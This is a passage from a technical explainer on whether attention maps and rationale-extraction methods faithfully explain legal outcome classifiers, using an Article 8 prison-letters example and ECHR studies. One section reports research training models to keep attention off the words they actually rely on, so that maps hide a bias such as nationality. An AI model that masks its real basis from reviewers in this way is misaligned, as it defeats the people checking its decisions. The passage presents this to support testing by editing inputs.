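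In a second experiment, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the model's output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. Many of the alternatives came close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01 both times.

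The exception was diabetes, where a few words in a record can give away a positive diagnosis, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction. A legal classifier that relies on a leaked phrase such as "the prohibition of discrimination" might behave the same way. Its attention map would then be more reliable in the cases where the model does the least legal reasoning.

#### The reply

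Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights did not come from any model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the component that computes them and searched for a new set for each text. The classifier in the prison case computes its weights from a learned query and learned keys, and it might never produce 0.4375, 0, 0 and 0.5625 for any set of facts.

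Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to imitate an original model's predictions while keeping their attention weights far from the original's. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the distance between the new model's prediction and the original's. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' attention weights, and *λ* sets how strongly training rewards that divergence.

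Training did produce such models. One film-review model had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, although the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between their weights was 0.615. On diabetes records, a model whose weights diverged about as much from the original's had an F1 score of 0.690, against 0.775 for the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but considerably less easy than they had appeared when separate weights were sought for each text.

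They also tested whether the weights were useful to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights of the model trained to differ. The original weights clearly contained some information about which words matter for judging a review. But a word can be informative for a task in general without having influenced a particular model's prediction, so this result doesn't establish whether an attention map is faithful.

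Their other objection was that attention provides *an* explanation, which need not be the only one. A court may similarly hold that a measure fails on two independent grounds. If the classifier could have reached "violation" from either F3 or F4, a map that highlights F3 isn't false. Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction can have several plausible explanations, but they want the model to highlight all of them. The disagreement affects what the builder of a trace may write. "F3 was among the facts the model drew on" is compatible with a similar statement about F4, but "the model relied on F3 rather than F4" contradicts it.

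The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that very different attention weights can accompany the same predictions, and they caution against relying on those weights to find the one faithful account of a model.

#### Checks that came out of the debate

A builder can use two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's checks. The first is to retrain the classifier with equal attention weights on every part of the text. On two sets of news articles, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so the learned weights contributed little to the classifier's performance. If an Article 8 classifier also performs about as well with equal weights, there is little reason to show anyone its attention map.

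The second is to train the classifier several times from different random starting points and compare the attention maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models on each of several tasks. The weights were fairly stable for short film reviews but varied a great deal between models for records of patients without diabetes. If one version of an Article 8 classifier highlights F3 and another highlights F1, and both predict a violation with the same confidence, much of the highlighting is due to chance.

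### Large weights can have small effects

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests whether the largest weight at least marks the part of the text that most affects the rest of the model. The models it studies sorted questions by topic and predicted ratings from reviews. Some were hierarchical attention networks, the design Chalkidis and colleagues used on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

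For each text, Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to 0, scaled up the other weights to add up to 1 again, and ran the rest of the model. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more, and where it didn't, the two weights were usually close. But for more than 80% of the texts in each dataset, neither removal changed the model's decision. They think this is partly because several sentences often carry the same signal, though they found the result surprising for texts that typically had ten sentences or fewer.

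Next, they removed weights from the largest down until the decision changed. This took fewer removals than using a random order, but often more than using an order based on gradients, computed here for each attention weight. For 10 of the 16 models in which words could influence one another's vectors, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the largest-first order for over half of the texts. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

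The four-fact example shows why a large weight can have a small effect. Let *o* be the output, *α*<sub>*j*</sub> the weight of a fact and *v*<sub>*j*</sub> its value. If the fact is removed and the other weights are scaled up, the output changes by

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

The effect of removing a fact depends on its weight and on how far its value is from the average. F3 has a weight of 0.53, but its value of 1 is close to the average of about 1.12, so removing it changes the output by only 0.14. F4 has a weight of 0.20 and a value of 2, and removing it changes the output by 0.21.

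Jain and Wallace compared the attention and deletion rankings of all the words in a text using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the BiLSTMs, the average *τ* ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets. Some of the disagreement may be noise from the many irrelevant words, whose order means little. But the same noise should have affected the rankings based on gradients and on deletion, and on nearly every dataset those two agreed much better with each other than either did with attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of Jain and Wallace's paper convincing.

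### A highlighted fact may count against the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so an attention map gives the same colour to facts that support the prediction and facts that oppose it. In the four-fact example, removing F4 lowers the output to 0.91, as expected of a fact that supports the prediction. Removing F3 raises the output to 1.27, because F3 was lowering the average.

Relying on attention weights could lead a lawyer to cite the other side's best evidence. Suppose the prison had found drugs in one of the applicant's earlier letters. A classifier might predict a violation despite this fact and still give it a large attention weight. A lawyer who assumed that the large weight meant the fact supported the prediction would list the drugs among the grounds for finding a violation.

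Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They removed the part of the input with the largest score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score implied. It counts as a violation if removing a part with a positive score makes the model more confident. They removed parts in three ways and averaged the results.

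| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The text models were LSTMs and convolutional networks, which process short stretches of words. Two of the four image models were transformers. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient removed most of the violations. This worked less well on the transformers, and violations generally became more common as the models got deeper.

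Liu and colleagues also found that common tests of explanations do not detect this problem. Two such tests are *sufficiency*, which measures how well the highlighted text alone preserves the prediction, and *comprehensiveness*, which measures how much the prediction weakens without it. Scores on both were much the same whether or not the top-ranked part had the right sign. A map can therefore score well on these tests even when the passage it highlights most strongly counts against the prediction.

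Even a signed score needs a stated comparison. In the four-fact example, the gradient for each weight is the fact's value, so weight times gradient gives F3 a score of 0.53 and F4 a score of 0.39. F3 still ranks first and appears to support the prediction. The gradient describes the effect of reducing F3's weight while the other weights stay the same, but deleting F3 from the text redistributes its weight to the other facts. Deletion is the more relevant comparison for Dun & Bradstreet-style explanations, which tell people how different data would have changed the result.

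One sign per fact is also not enough for Article 8, because a single score would merge F4's opposite effects on legal basis and necessity.

### Small vectors and attention sinks

In the earlier calculation, F4 contributed more than F3 because its value was larger. In a real model, each value is a vector, and a longer vector contributes more at the same weight. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020 to correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of its vector. The corrected score better reflects how much each position adds, but like the attention weight, it is never negative. It did about as badly as plain attention weights in the violation test.

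Small vectors also help explain how an attention sink can take most of the weight without dominating the result. If a head puts its surplus weight on a token whose vector is close to zero, such as the first token of the prompt, that token adds almost nothing to the result.

The builder should usually leave the sink out of a map and recompute the shares, but this can make a head seem to focus on a fact that received little weight. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its weight to the first token, 0.06 to F3 (the reading of the letters), 0.02 to F4 and 0.01 each to F1 and F2. The four facts together receive only a tenth of the weight, but without the first token, F3's share becomes 0.60 and the head appears to have concentrated on it. Printing the sink's share next to the map would warn the reader.

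### Positions that no longer stand for their own words

The mixing of information between positions that attention rollout is meant to track also happens in BiLSTMs. A BiLSTM's vector for "letters" in F2 may contain information from the words about suspicion in F4, so a large weight on "letters" could reflect the prison rule.

Jain and Wallace's results suggest that this mixing is a major reason why attention is unreliable. Jain and Wallace also tested simple models in which a word's vector depends on that word alone. On film reviews, the average agreement between attention and gradients was about 0.65 for these models and 0.37 for the BiLSTMs. Attention's agreement with deletion was also higher for the simple models, by about 0.375 on average across the datasets.

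Mixing can also make the vectors at different positions similar. If all four facts had the same value, the formula above would give an effect of 0 for removing any of them, whatever its weight. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) modified LSTMs to produce more varied vectors. When the most heavily weighted vectors were removed first, the modified model's decision changed after far fewer removals. In question answering, even an ordinary LSTM changed its decision after few removals, because it could not find the answer once the vectors for the answer's own words were erased.

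#### Attempts at repair

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, traced the problem to training. A model that learns only to classify whole texts has no incentive to preserve the identity of each word. They tried several remedies on BiLSTMs. One attaches each word's original vector to its mixed vector, another has the model guess hidden words while it learns to classify, and a third adds a penalty to the training loss:

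$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

Here *e*<sub>*t*</sub> is a word's original vector, *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is its mixed vector, *T* is the number of words and *δ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the mixed vectors move further from the original ones. Tutek and Šnajder report that such measures make attention a more credible explanation for recurrent models. They consider it a good sign when changing the weights changes the predictions, because fewer alternative explanations then remain.

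In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) tried to make attention weights better reflect what drives a model's decisions. They used five kinds of model, including one built on BERT, and multiplied each word's weighted vector by a learned score that depends only on the word, not its context. They then deleted the top-ranked word from each text and counted how often the decision changed.

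The results depended on how they ranked the words. In models that compute attention scores by multiplying vectors, as in the earlier calculation, ranking by weight times gradient changed the decision in 8.2% of texts without the repair and 11.3–12.6% with it. Ranking by weight alone changed it in 5.4% without the repair and no more than 4.8% with it. A builder who adopted the repair but still displayed plain weights would have gained nothing on this test.

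Scoring words without their context probably also works better for film reviews than for law. "Horrible" usually signals a negative review, but "suspected" can support either side of a case. It supports the state if staff read a letter because they suspected smuggling, and the applicant if they read it whether or not they suspected anything.

### Maps that hide what the model used

Developers can also train a model to put little attention on the words it relies on. Pruthi and colleagues did this in work from 2019 and 2020, which Tutek and Šnajder discuss, as do Chrysostomou and Aletras. Pruthi's team chose words they knew were relevant to a task and penalized the models during training for attending to them. The models stayed about as accurate as before, but their attention maps no longer highlighted those words. Tutek and Šnajder take this to mean that a model could rely on a bias in its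 data without its attention weights showing it.

Suppose an Article 8 classifier relies on the applicant's nationality, and its developer adds a training penalty for attention to country names. The attention map will stop highlighting those names, but if the classifier mixes information between positions, the nationality can still affect the prediction through neighbouring words. The developer may have sincerely believed that the penalty would stop the classifier from using nationality. A reviewer can check whether it did by changing the nationality in the text and running the classifier again.

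In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) used the same kind of penalty to make attention more informative. They trained an LSTM to detect how one person or thing in a sentence regards or affects another. Annotators had marked the words that showed this, and the penalty grew as the model's attention moved away from those words. Performance improved by 4 to 8 points, and a small number of annotated examples was enough to produce half the gain.

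Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the maps were faithful. They hid one word at a time to find the word whose absence lowered the model's confidence most, then checked how high attention ranked that word. They report that the trained attention focused on words the model relied on, but that on one of their tasks the ordinary attention did not.

Their result may not carry over to case files. In one of their two datasets, the decisive passage averaged fewer than two words, such as "respect" in "I respect my collaborator". A lawyer would mark all of F4, whose importance depends on what Article 8 requires. Training attention on lawyers' markings will usually make the maps more plausible to lawyers, almost by design. A test such as hiding the marked words is needed to find out whether the maps have also become more faithful.

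### What changes with large language models

The arithmetic behind these problems also applies to large language models. Softmax weights are non-negative, value vectors differ in length, and many layers of attention thoroughly mix information across positions. The error rates measured on LSTMs don't apply, because a language model has many attention heads and no single attention map to test.

AT2, the method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that learns how much to rely on each head, gives the most direct evidence that language models' attention weights can still be useful. To predict the effect of removing several passages at once, AT2 adds up the scores of the passages that remain. These predictions were good even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging the heads did badly.

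They also tried AT2 on chains of thought from a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scoring each sentence by how much the final answer depended on it. For a legal system, this could help show whether a paragraph on necessity contributed to the conclusion or merely came before it. The test questions, however, were about reading comprehension and opinions on world affairs.

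Learning the coefficients takes roughly as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but it only has to be done once per model. The coefficients are unlikely to transfer between models. The largest ones were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly in Llama-3.1-8B.

AT2 also scores passages as if the effects of removing them add up. In legal files, this assumption is often wrong. Suppose the prison rule appears both on page 9 and in a letter from the governor, and either copy is enough for the model to predict a violation. Deleting one copy has no effect, but deleting both changes the prediction. Additive scores would split the credit between the copies and wrongly predict that deleting just one lowers the model's confidence.

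A high AT2 score is also no evidence that a passage legally supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the sources that influence a statement from those that support it. For example, a model may depend heavily on *Jankauskas* and still misstate what the court decided.

### What a lawyer can infer from a heat map

Attention weights are most trustworthy as explanations when a model processes each sentence separately and then applies a single attention layer over the sentences. They are more credible if the model performs worse with equal weights, if retraining produces similar weights, and most importantly, if deleting the highlighted sentences changes the prediction. Attention-over-Sentences has this design, but its figure of 0.122 on European cases shows that it still fails the deletion test most of the time.

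In such a model, a very small weight can be more informative than a large one. If a sentence has a weight of 0.001 in every head, its vector had little effect on the averages unless that vector was unusually large in magnitude. A lawyer could reasonably infer that the sentence contributed little, although even a tiny change can flip a borderline prediction. In a deep model, a small weight doesn't justify this inference, because the sentence's content may have reached the output through other positions.

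The table applies these limits to statements a lawyer might make after seeing the map of the prison case, without any further tests.

| Statement | Does the map justify it? |
|---|---|
| "The classifier gave F3 the largest weight in this layer." | Yes. The map records this part of the calculation. |
| "We should test what happens without F3." | Yes, but F4 needs a test too because it matters in law. |
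| "The classifier predicted a violation because staff read the letters." | No. The prediction may be the same without F3. |
| "F3 helped the applicant." | No. The weight has no sign. |
| "The classifier overlooked the prison rule." | No. F4 can have a large effect despite a small weight. |
| "The classifier found the reading disproportionate." | No. The weights don't link facts to elements. |
| "Nationality played no part." | No. The information may have reached the output through other words. |

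An attention map can also give reason to distrust a model, as *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) notes for models that focus on the wrong parts of the data. If an Article 8 classifier puts most of its attention weight on the name of the prison, the applicant's lawyer has good reason to ask the deployer to change the name and rerun the case.

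## Testing which facts a prediction depends on

Changing the case file and running the model again can reveal more than reading an attention map. If the Article 8 classifier becomes much less confident of a violation when someone deletes F4 (the prison rule), that is evidence that the prediction depended on F4, whatever its attention weight. Developers have turned this idea into a procedure with four steps:

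1. Divide the case into units, such as words, sentences or paragraphs.
2. Score each unit by how much it contributed to the prediction.
3. Select the highest-scoring units as the *rationale*, the passages offered as the reason for the prediction.
4. Run the model on the rationale alone, then on the text without it.

The first three steps produce an explanation, and the fourth can show that it is wrong.

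### Scoring the facts

The unit of text being scored affects how a lawyer can use the result. Single words give the most detail, but "suspected" means little without the "whether or not anyone" before it. Paragraphs keep the meaning intact, but if one paragraph contains both F3 and F4, their effects can't be scored separately. The most useful unit for legal work is usually a whole fact, including every passage in the file that states it. Someone has to mark those passages by hand, which is practical for one important case but not for thousands.

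*Deletion* scores a unit by removing it, or replacing it with neutral mask tokens, and recording how far the model's confidence in its original prediction falls. Suppose the classifier gives a violation a probability of 0.90 on the full prison file, 0.89 without F1, 0.86 without F2, 0.78 without F3 and 0.66 without F4. F4 then has the highest score, 0.24, followed by F3 with 0.12. Deletion needs one extra run per unit and no access to the model's internals, so it also works on a commercial language model. If the provider doesn't report probabilities, the builder can compare the model's answers with and without each unit, preferably over several runs because the answers may vary.

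*Integrated gradients* does need the internals. A plain gradient can mislead when the model is already certain, because a tiny change to F4 may do nothing at a probability of 0.99 even if F4 is what made the model so certain. Integrated gradients therefore starts from an uninformative input *b*, such as a row of padding tokens, moves in small steps to the real input *x*, and adds up the gradients along the way. For a model score *f*, the attribution of the *i*-th number in the input is

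$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b + t(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The attributions add up to the difference between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*b*). They can be positive or negative, so unlike attention weights, they can distinguish facts that support a prediction from facts that count against it.

*LIME* makes many copies of the text with different parts missing and records the prediction for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those predictions, giving more influence to the copies that most resemble the original. Each part's weight in the sum is its score. The sum fits badly when one fact's effect depends on another, for example if F3 and F4 have little effect separately but a large effect together.

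*Learned masks* search for a whole rationale at once. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, adapt one such method, MaRC, to court cases. MaRC gives each token a value *λ* between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible) and adjusts these values to minimise

$$-L(\tilde{x}, c) + L(\tilde{x}^{c}, c) + \Omega_\lambda + \Omega_\sigma$$

Here *c* is the predicted class, the first *x̃* is the text with the mask applied, and the second is the text with the reversed mask applied. *L* is the log of the probability the model gives to *c*. The first two terms favour a mask that keeps the text needed for the prediction and leaves little of use in the rest. The third term penalises long rationales, and the fourth favours unbroken passages over scattered words.

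### Keeping only the rationale, then removing it

Suppose the builder selects F3 and F4 as the rationale *R*. Running the model on *R* alone gives its sufficiency, and running it without *R* gives its comprehensiveness. Let *p* be the probability of the original prediction, *x* the full text and *x*∖*R* the text without the rationale. Namazov and colleagues start from

$$\mathrm{Suff}(R) = 1 - \max(0,\; p(x) - p(R))$$

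$$\mathrm{Comp}(R) = \max(0,\; p(x) - p(x \setminus R))$$

They then correct both for the model's prediction on an empty text, in which every word is masked. Suff(0) is the sufficiency of that text.

$$\mathrm{NormSuff}(R) = \frac{\mathrm{Suff}(R) - \mathrm{Suff}(0)}{1 - \mathrm{Suff}(0)} \qquad \mathrm{NormComp}(R) = \frac{\mathrm{Comp}(R)}{1 - \mathrm{Suff}(0)}$$

Take invented probabilities of 0.90 on the full text, 0.84 on F3 and F4 alone, 0.55 without them and 0.50 on the empty text.

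| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suff(R) | 1 − (0.90 − 0.84) | 0.94 |
| Suff(0) | 1 − (0.90 − 0.50) | 0.60 |
| NormSuff | (0.94 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) | 0.85 |
| Comp(R) | 0.90 − 0.55 | 0.35 |
| NormComp | 0.35 / (1 − 0.60) | 0.875 |

The full text raises the model's confidence by 0.40 compared with an empty text. F3 and F4 alone recover 85% of that gain, and removing them eliminates 87.5% of it. Without the correction, almost any rationale would look sufficient for a classifier that predicts a violation with a probability of 0.85 from an empty text. But the corrected scores become unstable when the gain is small. If the empty text gave 0.88, the gain would be only 0.02, and a change of 0.01 in one probability would move a score by 50 percentage points.

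#### Facts that appear twice

Suppose again that a letter from the governor repeats the prison rule. If the builder removes F3 and F4 only from their original pages, the letter remains and the classifier still gives a violation a probability of 0.86. NormComp falls from 0.875 to 0.04/0.40 = 0.10, although the prison rule matters to the prediction as much as before. If the builder removes F3 and both copies of the rule, the probability drops to 0.55 again and NormComp returns to 0.875. This is the main reason to treat all appearances of a fact as one unit.

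The repetition can also make the two measures rank rationales in opposite order. The figures below are again invented.

| Rationale | *p* on it alone | *p* without it | NormSuff | NormComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3 and one copy of F4 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Both copies of F4 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse each other's rankings in this way, and argue that neither measure is necessarily flawed. A highlighted passage can mean "the prediction depends on this" or "this is enough for the prediction", and each claim needs its own test. The paper concludes that the intended use has to justify the choice of test.

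The first claim is the relevant one for telling people how different data would have changed the result, as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests doing. A clerk who reads only the highlighted passages before checking a prediction needs the second. A trace should be labeled with the claim it supports, because readers who see shaded text will probably assume both.

### What to put in place of a deleted fact

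Deleting F4 leaves the legal outcome open, so a legally sound model's prediction should become uncertain rather than switch to a win for the state. A sharper test replaces F4 with the earlier variation, in which the rule required reasonable suspicion and staff had it. The predicted probability of a violation should then fall further than after deleting F4.

A procedure from consumer credit also replaces facts instead of deleting them. American lenders who refuse credit must state their principal reasons, and those reasons must describe the factors "actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for finding these reasons. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve. The method switches groups of related features, in every possible order, from the reference's values to the applicant's. It then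 averages the effect of each group and names the groups with the largest averages. The result depends on the choice of reference, just as the result in the prison case depends on whether the tester replaces F4 with silence or with a lawful rule.

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with edits that should change a legal result, such as altering the defendant's intent or the amount stolen, and edits that should not. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for changing its prediction when it should and 0.69 for then choosing the correct statutes. A system that passes GPT-5.2's output through a logic solver scored 0.84 and 0.77. Both did far worse at keeping their predictions when they should not change, with GPT-5.2 scoring 0.06 and the solver system 0.26. But the edits in that test were attacks, such as instructions to reach a particular verdict,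 so the low scores don't measure how the models react when a tester deletes an ordinary irrelevant fact.

Even irrelevant text can change a model's answers. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), language models did worse on multiple-choice legal questions when researchers surrounded each question with descriptions of beautiful scenery. Part of the effect of any edit may therefore be unrelated to the fact it targets. As a control, the tester can also delete a passage of similar length that has no bearing on the case. If deleting F4 lowers the prediction by 0.24 and the control lowers it by 0.02, F4 probably matters to the model. If the control lowers it by 0.20, the result for F4 is very little evidence that the model relies on that fact.

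### A comparison on Strasbourg cases

Namazov and colleagues applied these measures to predictions about the European Court of Human Rights after correcting the data. They found that only 1,143 of the 5,263 cases labelled "no violation" in Chalkidis and colleagues' 2019 dataset were real findings of no violation. Most of the others were *inadmissible*, meaning the court had rejected the complaint without deciding whether the state had violated a right. Some were violations that the original keyword search had missed.

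They built a new dataset from the court's public database, covering judgments up to December 2025. It has 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. They excluded cases in which the court found the same article both violated and not violated, which can happen when a case includes several complaints under one article. For the experiments, they drew 1,573 of the violation cases so that the two outcomes were equally common. They then trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to tell the two outcomes apart. It reached an F1 score of 0.77 overall, 0.83 on Article 8 and 0.76 on Article 6 (fair trial).

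MaRC was tested against ISR, a method that Chrysostomou and Aletras published in 2022. For each case, ISR tries several ways of scoring tokens, including attention, integrated gradients and LIME, and several rationale lengths. It keeps the rationale whose removal changes the model's output most. The table compares MaRC and ISR with some of the individual scoring methods and with randomly chosen passages.

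| Method | NormSuff | NormComp | F1 on the rationale alone | F1 without the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Raw attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

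The random row is the baseline for the other rows. Removing random passages already eliminates 45% of the model's gain in confidence, so a comprehensiveness score of 0.45 is no evidence that an explanation found the passages the prediction depends on. Raw attention and integrated gradients score slightly below 0.45. The baseline is probably high partly because texts with passages removed are unlike anything in the model's training data.

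MaRC's lead is also less impressive than it looks. Its search favours text that preserves the prediction when kept and weakens it when removed, which is almost exactly what sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure. Methods tend to score well on the measures they optimise. ISR, for example, chooses text by the effect of removing it, and it does well on comprehensiveness but hardly beats chance on sufficiency.

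Raw attention shows the opposite pattern. Its normalised scores are close to chance, but LEGAL-BERT reached an F1 score of 0.73 using only the attention-based passages, close to its 0.77 on full texts. F1 depends only on whether the predicted label is right, while the normalised measures change with any loss of confidence.

#### The retraining test

The methods select rationales of different lengths, which makes their scores hard to compare. Namazov and colleagues therefore also used RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), a test that removes the same share of tokens for every method. They masked the highest-ranked tokens in all the training and test cases, trained a new classifier on what remained, and measured how far performance fell. A method is better if removing a few of its top tokens makes performance fall sharply.

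Raw attention did best on this test. ISR beat MaRC, the reverse of their order on the normalised measures, and neither came first.

ROAR shows that the tokens with high attention weights carry information about the outcome that a new classifier can't easily get elsewhere. Because the test replaces the original classifier, it doesn't show that the original relied on those tokens in a particular case, so it doesn't establish that attention maps explain predictions. Deleting F4 from the file is a more direct test of whether this model used F4 in this prediction.

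#### What the legal experts found

Two lawyers took part in the main comparison. Expert A read only the facts of ten cases, five under Article 6 and five under Article 8, and knew that the court had found a violation in each. Expert A marked the passages that supported this result. Expert B then saw only the passages selected by Expert A and by each of the two methods, and judged whether each set supported a finding of violation and whether it was sufficient to infer one.

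Nine of the ten ISR sets and seven of the ten MaRC sets failed on both counts. Many consisted of fragments. From *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat, ISR selected 25 snippets such as "in moscow . 9 . on 10", which B called random words. Expert A chose whole paragraphs or long continuous passages, but across the ten cases A's selections were shorter than MaRC's (3,959 tokens versus 5,183), and B found them far more sufficient.

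Some of this failure comes from using sentence fragments as the unit. A builder could extend each fragment to the full sentence and rerun the keep-and-remove tests on the longer passages. But readability alone wouldn't solve the problem. In a preliminary round on five other cases, experts who could consult the surrounding text judged each passage separately and found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome.

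Because expert time is expensive, Namazov and colleagues also asked three language models to do B's job. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance.

| Judge, without examples | Agreement on sufficiency | Agreement on support |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (70B) | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2 (27B) | −0.03 | −0.23 |

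Even the highest value indicates only fair agreement, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.71. Showing the models some of B's earlier judgments raised Gemma's agreement on sufficiency to 0.20 but lowered Llama's to 0.30. All three are older open-weight models, so the result may not hold for current ones. Anyone who wants to use a newer model as a judge would have to repeat the comparison with a lawyer's judgments.

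The expert findings come from one person's judgment of ten cases, all of them violations. If seven of ten sets fail, the true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. B could probably also tell the human selections from the machine ones, because only the human ones read like normal text. The evidence is convincing that these methods often give lawyers unusable passages, but it is too limited to establish exact rates.

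### Models that predict from the wrong facts

More than half of the 25 fragments from *Malayevy* contain a paragraph number, which makes them worthless to a lawyer as reasons. The explanation could still be accurate if the model relies on paragraph numbers. Namazov and colleagues didn't test whether it does, but an earlier study found a model that did.

In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues examined models trained on the 2019 dataset, in which about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible and labelled "no violation". The facts of nearly all the inadmissible cases opened with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. In admissible cases, that information was in a separate section that the dataset left out. Paragraph numbering began in that section, so the facts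 of admissible cases started at a higher number. A model could thus recognise many "no violation" cases from low paragraph numbers or the word "represented", without learning anything about human rights.

The baseline model relied on signals such as paragraph numbers and the word "represented". When the researchers removed paragraph numbers from the test cases, its F1 score fell from 81 to 51. Inserting "represented" into a case with a violation could flip the prediction. A model retrained without paragraph numbers scored 83, so the shortcut was unnecessary. The original score of 81 did not reveal the problem because the test cases contained the same signals as the training cases.

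The researchers also looked for *confounders* other than text length and the accused state. They trained simple decision trees to predict outcomes from words, removed the words the trees used, and repeated the process. An expert on the Strasbourg court then sorted the removed words into legally relevant and spurious ones. This took much less of the expert's time than annotating cases.

Finally, they added components to the model to predict the accused state, the text length and the spurious words from its internal representation. Training penalised the representation whenever these predictions were correct, so the model learned to discard the information.

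To see whether this helped, they compared the paragraphs that integrated gradients ranked highest with those an expert had marked. If the expert had marked five paragraphs, for example, they counted how many of those were in the model's top five. When the task was to predict which articles the state had violated, the share of matches was 37% for random scores, 40% for the baseline and 46% after all the corrections. Prediction performance barely changed. The corrections increased the overlap with the expert's choices, but more than half of the model's top paragraphs were still ones the expert had not marked.

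Those results are from 2022, and a 2024 comparison is also dated by now. In *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) ranked paragraphs with integrated gradients and with *contrastive explanations*, which explain why the model predicted one outcome rather than another. They then compared the rankings with the paragraphs the court had cited in its reasoning and found practically no relation, with correlations between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value. In a child custody case, the two paragraphs that the contrastive method ranked highest for "no violation" of Article 6 described a procedural mistake by the father, which supported the prediction, and the mother's refusal to cooperate, which arguably did not.

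### Separating the joint effects of phrases

Deleting one fact at a time can't show how facts combine. A prediction may depend on F3 and F4 together (an AND relation), or on either of two copies of the prison rule (an OR relation). *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of effect by masking phrases in every possible combination.

For two phrases *a* and *b*, the basic calculation compares four versions of the text. If *v* is the model's score for its answer, the joint effect is

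$$v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither})$$

Suppose *v* is 2.0 with both F3 and F4, 0.2 with F3 alone, 0.5 with F4 alone and 0 with neither. The joint effect is 1.3, so most of the score depends on having both facts. For two copies of the prison rule, *v* might be 2.0 with either copy alone and 2.0 with both. The formula then gives −2.0, which is awkward to interpret. A single OR effect of 2.0 describes the pattern exactly. Chen and colleagues therefore split the score between AND and OR effects, and look for the split that minimizes the total size of the effects.

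In each case, senior lawyers picked ten phrases, which gives 1,024 versions of the text. A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers labelled each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden to the judgment. An AND effect counts as reliable if it includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. An OR effect counts as reliable in proportion to its share of relevant phrases.

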